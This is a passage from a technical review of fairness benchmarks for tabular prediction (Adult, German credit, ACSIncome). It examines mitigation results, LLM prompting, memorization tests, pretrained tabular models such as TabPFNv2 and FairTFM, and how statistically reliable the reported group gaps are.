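- On Student Performance by age, there was a clear gap, and even the lowest level of mitigation removed most of it.

The starting gap on Adult is smaller than the 17 to 20 points that other researchers find, probably because the unmitigated model predicted a high income for very few people of either sex. When mitigation began, accuracy fell and the F1 score, which rewards finding people with the favourable label, rose. This would happen if the model started predicting a high income for more people. The result for Adult may therefore reflect this method's starting point more than the dataset.

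The Student Performance dataset is a doubtful replacement. It has little bias between the sexes to mitigate. Its age groups are pupils aged 18 or over and younger pupils. Legast and colleagues note that pupils are usually older because they failed earlier years, which many people would accept as a fair predictor of exam results.

### Whether to retire the old datasets

Legast and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that researchers should avoid Adult, COMPAS and German credit unless they can justify using them. The arguments against Adult are its age, its arbitrary income threshold and evidence that results on one dataset don't predict results on another. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) still uses Adult for two of its six fairness tests, one by sex and one by race.

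Han and colleagues advise against three of the five census tasks that Ding and colleagues created as replacements for Adult, because a network trained without mitigation shows almost no gap between groups on them. On the employment task, the demographic parity gap between the sexes is 0.6 points, which leaves a mitigation method almost nothing to reduce. ACSIncome is a much better choice because it has steady gaps of 9 to 10 points by sex and by race, but it covers only the United States.

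With Adult, researchers train and test a network on the same possibly biased labels. SchoolPerformance, which Defrance and colleagues include in their benchmark, has two labels for each of its 856 pupils, one recording people's guesses about how the pupil would do and one recording the actual result. A researcher can train a network on the biased guesses and test it on the actual results to see whether reducing the gap really lowers accuracy. However, the dataset is small, so it has many of the same sampling problems as German credit.

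Continuity with earlier papers is a weak reason to keep using Adult. Preprocessing and splits vary so much between papers that researchers have to rerun the old methods anyway, and they could run them on ACSIncome with little more effort.

Adult is more useful as a quick check. Networks train on it in a couple of minutes, its demographic parity gaps are large and steady, and a method that can't reduce them probably has a bug or a serious flaw. It therefore seems worth keeping as a first test, with the main claims based on ACSIncome in several states and on a varied set of other data.

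German credit is harder to defend even for that purpose. With age as the protected attribute, it can show that the code runs and that a method doesn't collapse on a small dataset, but it can rarely show that one method is better than another. Researchers studying lending would do better with the far larger set of US mortgage records that Cooper and colleagues used.

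## Language models and pretrained tabular models on the two datasets

Researchers now also test models already trained on other data, unlike the networks described so far, which were trained on Adult or German credit. A large language model takes a person's record as text and generates an answer. A pretrained tabular model takes the record as a table row, along with other rows whose labels are known. Neither needs new training, so researchers can't repeat the test with different starting weights. On Adult, a pretrained tabular model has about the same gap between the sexes as an ordinary network, while language models given no labelled examples mostly have a larger gap.

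### How a row becomes text

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on both datasets. In the prompt for Adult, they tell the model to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year and name the two permitted answers. They then list ten of the person's features, such as "occupation: Sales", and end with "Answer:". The researcher can also put examples, which are other people's records with the answers filled in, before the record in question.

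Other researchers word the same row differently. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) joins each feature to its value with "is". *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) replaces the dataset's codes with plain descriptions and drops the sex and race columns. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) turns the row into a narrative and tells the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible, but leaves marital status in the text.

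A prompt can also leave out information the model needs. Liu and colleagues' prompt doesn't say that the data are from 1994, when $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of incomes. If a model's predictions reflect incomes in a more recent year, it would probably predict incomes above $50,000 too often.

On German credit, the wrong labels in the old UCI table become a real problem with language models, which take the words as input rather than the codes. A researcher who uses the old table tells the model that the borrowers with the healthiest accounts have no checking account, and that nearly everyone is a foreign worker. The sex given in the prompt is also unreliable, so a gap by sex can show how the model responds to the word "female" but not how it treats women.

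### Which sources of variation remain

| | Network trained on the dataset | Language model with a prompt | Pretrained tabular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | New in each run | Fixed by the developer | Fixed by the developer |
| Wording of the record | No effect | Can change the answer | No effect |
| Labelled records used | The whole training set | Often 0 to 50 | Up to 10,000 in TabPFNv2 |
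| Random sampling of answers | None | Possible | None |
| Choice of test people | Matters | Matters | Matters |

A pretrained model's fixed weights come from one random training run. Everyone who uses the model has the same weights, so rerunning the evaluation cannot show how much the fairness gap would change if the developer trained the model again.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. At a temperature setting of 0 it picks the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it picks at random according to the probabilities. This randomness seems to have little effect on group gaps on Adult. In five runs without examples, Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points in the demographic parity difference.

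The choice of examples matters more. High-earning women are 3.6% of Adult, so a random set of 16 examples includes none of them 56% of the time, and a set of 50 includes none 16% of the time. Liu and colleagues drew 50 new examples for each test person, so the effects of unusual sets largely averaged out, and the standard deviation of the gap was 0.5 points. If a bank used one fixed prompt for all its applicants, these effects would not average out, even with a larger test set.

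*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compares ways of choosing 16 examples for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. On Adult, the average demographic parity gap by sex ranged from 8.8 to 22.0 points across these methods. This range is wider than random choice alone would produce because the methods differ by design. Tenorio and colleagues likewise found that results on tabular data were so sensitive to the choice of examples and instructions that the results are weak evidence about bias in the model itself.

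*Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering the examples given to language models changed their performance on general language tasks almost as much as choosing new examples, with average standard deviations of 0.020 and 0.023 respectively. It did not measure fairness gaps, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on Adult or German credit.

### Gaps on Adult, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

The table gives absolute gaps by sex on Adult for language models given no examples. The first row is from Liu and colleagues, and the rest are from *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, which uses a different prompt and three random splits.

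| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 79% | 39.9 points | 48.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 26.2 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75.0% | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 29.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 26.2 | 31.6 |
| Four conventional models trained on Adult, average | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |

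Every language model in the table has a larger demographic parity gap than the labels, which have a gap of 19.5 points. GPT-5 is much more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, but its demographic parity gap is the same and its equal opportunity gap is larger.

GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for 46% of men and 6.5% of women, while the true shares in Adult are 30% and 11%. Accurate knowledge of 1994 incomes would produce a smaller gap. When Liu and colleagues removed sex from the prompt, the gap fell from 39.9 to 28.7 points. They conclude that the model learned social biases from its training text. This seems right, although they tried only one wording of the prompt.

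Giving GPT-3.5 fifty examples reduced the gap to 25.7 points. Reversing the labels in those examples reduced it to 14.8, but accuracy fell to about 64%, worse than predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model by training it further on Adult. The gap fell to 19.0 points, close to the gap in the labels, but the gap's standard deviation over five runs rose to 3.5 points because further training brought back much of the random variation that a fixed model avoids.

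*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* concludes that conventional mitigation methods beat those for language models, with significantly smaller gaps in 13 of 18 comparisons. The tests treat results from different methods and models as separate observations, although they all come from the same three splits, which overstates the significance. The conclusion still looks sound for Adult, where GPT-5 and the other newer models didn't reverse it. The paper's "Credit" dataset covers 30,000 payment-card customers and is not the German credit dataset.

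### German credit: 98% approved, then 34%

Without examples, GPT-3.5 classified about 98% of both men and women as good credit risks, and the demographic parity gap was 0.4 points. With 50 examples, that share fell to about 34% for each sex, but the gap rose only to 1.1 points.

The test set was also very small. The published rates fit a set of 42 people recorded as women, 19 of them good borrowers, and 63 recorded as men, 36 of them good borrowers. Only 52% of these 105 people were good borrowers, compared with 70% in the full dataset. Liu and colleagues used a nine-column version of the data and probably dropped rows with blank account columns, which would remove the 394 borrowers with the healthiest accounts.

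With so few people, the standard error of the equal opportunity difference is about 14 points. The standard deviation over the five runs with examples was only 2.6 points, because every run used the same 105 people. So the near-zero gap would not be evidence that GPT-3.5 treats men and women alike even if the sex column were reliable, which it is not.

### Balanced test sets make gaps look smaller

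Many studies of language models use a test set with equal numbers from each combination of group and label. Tenorio and colleagues did so with 1,000 people from Adult and 300 from German credit. Half of each group then has the favourable label, so a group's approval rate is ½TPR + ½FPR, and

demographic parity difference = ½[(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (FPR₀ − FPR₁)]

This is the average odds difference. The difference in base rates, which produces most of Adult's usual demographic parity gap, has dropped out.

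*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compares balanced and random test sets of 512 people from Adult. The demographic parity gap, averaged over the mitigation methods, was 138% larger on the random sets. The equal opportunity gap was 50% larger, which is odd because changing the mix of labels shouldn't systematically affect true positive rates.

The larger equal opportunity gaps that the paper reports on random sets may be mostly noise. A random set of 512 people contains about 18 high-earning women, while a balanced one contains 128. If a model identified 60% of high earners of either sex, sampling error alone would produce an average absolute gap of about 10 points on the random set and 5 on the balanced one. The paper is right, however, that balanced sets hide real differences in approval rates.

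### What language models remember of Adult

Adult has been on the internet for decades, so a language model may have seen the test answers during training. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this and ran them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- The header test shows the model the first rows of the file and asks for the next ones. Both models passed on Adult, and in one example GPT-4 reproduced seven rows exactly.
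- The row completion test starts at a random place in the file. Neither model completed any of 250 rows.
- The feature completion test hides one nearly unique value in a row. For Adult this was the survey weight, and again both models scored 0 out of 250.
- The first token test asks only for the first piece of the next row. GPT-4 was right 27% of the time, compared with 26% for the best simple guess.

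The models had therefore memorized the top of the file, which appears in many tutorials, but the tests found no sign that they had memorized the rest. By contrast, GPT-4 completed 222 of 250 random rows of a popular dataset about passengers on the *Titanic*. These tests can prove memorization but can't rule it out, and the result may not hold for newer models, since larger models tend to memorize more.

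Bordt and colleagues also disguised the data to see whether accuracy fell. GPT-4 was 81% accurate on Adult both in its original form and after they slightly altered the numbers. Renaming the columns and removing the dataset's name lowered accuracy to 79%. On the *Titanic* data, altering details alone cut it from 96% to 82%. When they replaced Adult's column names with X1, X2 and so on and converted every value to a standardised number, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 63%, so its performance on Adult evidently depended mostly on the meaning of the words.

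They did not measure fairness, but the effect of memorization on a fairness score is easy to work out. Suppose a model recalls the true label for a share m of test people, equally often in every group and for both labels. Let D be the gap in the labels, and let G and E be the model's demographic parity and equal opportunity differences for people it doesn't recall. Then

measured demographic parity difference = mD + (1 − m)G

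measured equal opportunity difference = (1 − m)E

If a model recalled half the labels, its measured equal opportunity gap would be half as large as its gap on new people, and its demographic parity gap would move towards the 19.5-point gap in the labels. The share of Adult labels that GPT-4 recalls is probably close to zero. Even if it had memorized the first 20 rows, a random test set of 1,000 people would include fewer than one of those rows on average.

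Both models could also generate fictional people whose features correlated as they do in Adult. They may have learned the dataset's link between sex and income without memorizing any individual record, so a prompt without examples isn't fully independent of the data.

Bordt and colleagues did not test German credit. GPT-3.5's accuracy on that dataset was between 47% and 61%, which suggests that it wasn't recalling labels. However, Liu and colleagues had reworded the records, which could have prevented recall.

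### Predicting from example rows

A pretrained tabular model learns from a very large number of tables. In each one, it sees some rows with labels and has to predict the labels of the others. After this training its weights θ stay fixed, and it predicts the label of a new person x from n labelled rows:

p = f_θ(x; (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ))

For Adult, the labelled rows are people from the training file. The model compares the new person with them in a single pass.

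Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested three pretrained tabular models in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*. On Adult, TabPFNv2 was 85.7% accurate, with a demographic parity gap of 17.0 points and an equal opportunity gap of 8.8 points. The paper's table doesn't specify the protected attribute, but the figures closely match those of an ordinary neural network when men and women are compared. The two models learn from Adult in very different ways yet produce nearly the same gap, which suggests that most of it comes from the data.

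TabPFNv2 accepts at most 10,000 labelled rows. German credit fits in full, but researchers have to draw a random sample from Adult, which adds a source of variation. In experiments with 100 to 5,000 rows, the fairness gaps rose slightly at first and levelled off at about 700 rows, roughly the size of a German credit training set.

Correlation removal, a standard mitigation method, made the protected attribute easier to predict on German credit. The method adjusts every other column by an amount that depends on the protected attribute, so that no linear relationship with it remains. But if a column of zeros and ones shifts by a different amount for each group, the new values reveal each person's group. TabPFNv2 predicted the protected attribute with 72.5% accuracy before the adjustment and 100% after it.

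A better method kept only labelled rows where the protected attribute was hard to predict from the other columns. On Adult, this would exclude most people recorded as "Husband" or "Wife". The demographic parity gap fell to 5.5 points and accuracy to 82.1%.

### A model trained to be fair on synthetic tables

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built fairness into pretraining. They pretrained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 artificial tables, each with 150 rows and six features. In each table, one randomly chosen column served as the protected attribute. The pretraining was adversarial. The adversary took the model's internal representation of each row as input, and λ again set the adversary's weight.

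FairTFM was trained only on synthetic tables, so it can't have memorized Adult or German credit. The main tests used 120 tasks from newer census data, including ACSIncome, and the headline improvement of 32% to 75% is for those tasks. Another twelve tasks came from six other datasets. Three of these tasks used Adult, one each for gender, race and age, and two used German credit, one each for gender and age.

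| Average over the 12 tasks | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, no fairness training | 79.3% | 9.7 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 75.2% | 4.9 points |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 70.8% | 1.1 points |

With λ at 0.7, the average gap was about half that of TabPFNv2.5. The paper gives no separate results for the 12 tasks, so the reduction on Adult could be larger or smaller, and there may have been none on German credit.

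The result for λ = 25 has a more basic problem, because at least one of its two figures can't be what it's labeled as. The paper reports a gap of 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 10 points over three seeds. Absolute gaps can't be negative, so three that average 1.1 can have a standard deviation of at most 1.1 × √3, or 1.9. Even 36 separate results, one for each task and seed, could reach only 6.6. If 1.1 is a median instead of a mean, for example, several tasks could still have large gaps.

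If the figure is a true average, the model probably predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone in German credit. A perfectly balanced model that approved 70% of 200 test borrowers would still show gaps of about 6.6 points by age and 5.6 by recorded sex, by chance. Those two tasks alone would add about one point to the average over 12 tasks.

### What three seeds can establish

With three runs, the 95% margin of error for an average gap is about 2.5 times the standard deviation between runs. An ordinary network's demographic parity gap by sex on Adult has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between splits, so the margin is 1.7 points. Three runs would be enough to confirm that a method had halved a gap of 17 points. The gap by age on German credit has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the margin is 15 points, which is larger than the gap.

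Three seeds are also too few to rank methods that perform similarly. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all three runs a quarter of the time.

The seeds probably changed only the split, because Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues describe one pretrained checkpoint for each λ. Each checkpoint comes from one random set of starting weights and synthetic tables. Another pretraining run with the same λ might produce a model with different gaps, and their results would not measure that difference. They have released the checkpoints and the prediction code, so anyone could run FairTFM on hundreds of splits of Adult and German credit without training anything. Measuring the variation from pretraining would take more work, but the model has only six layers and is small enough to train several times.
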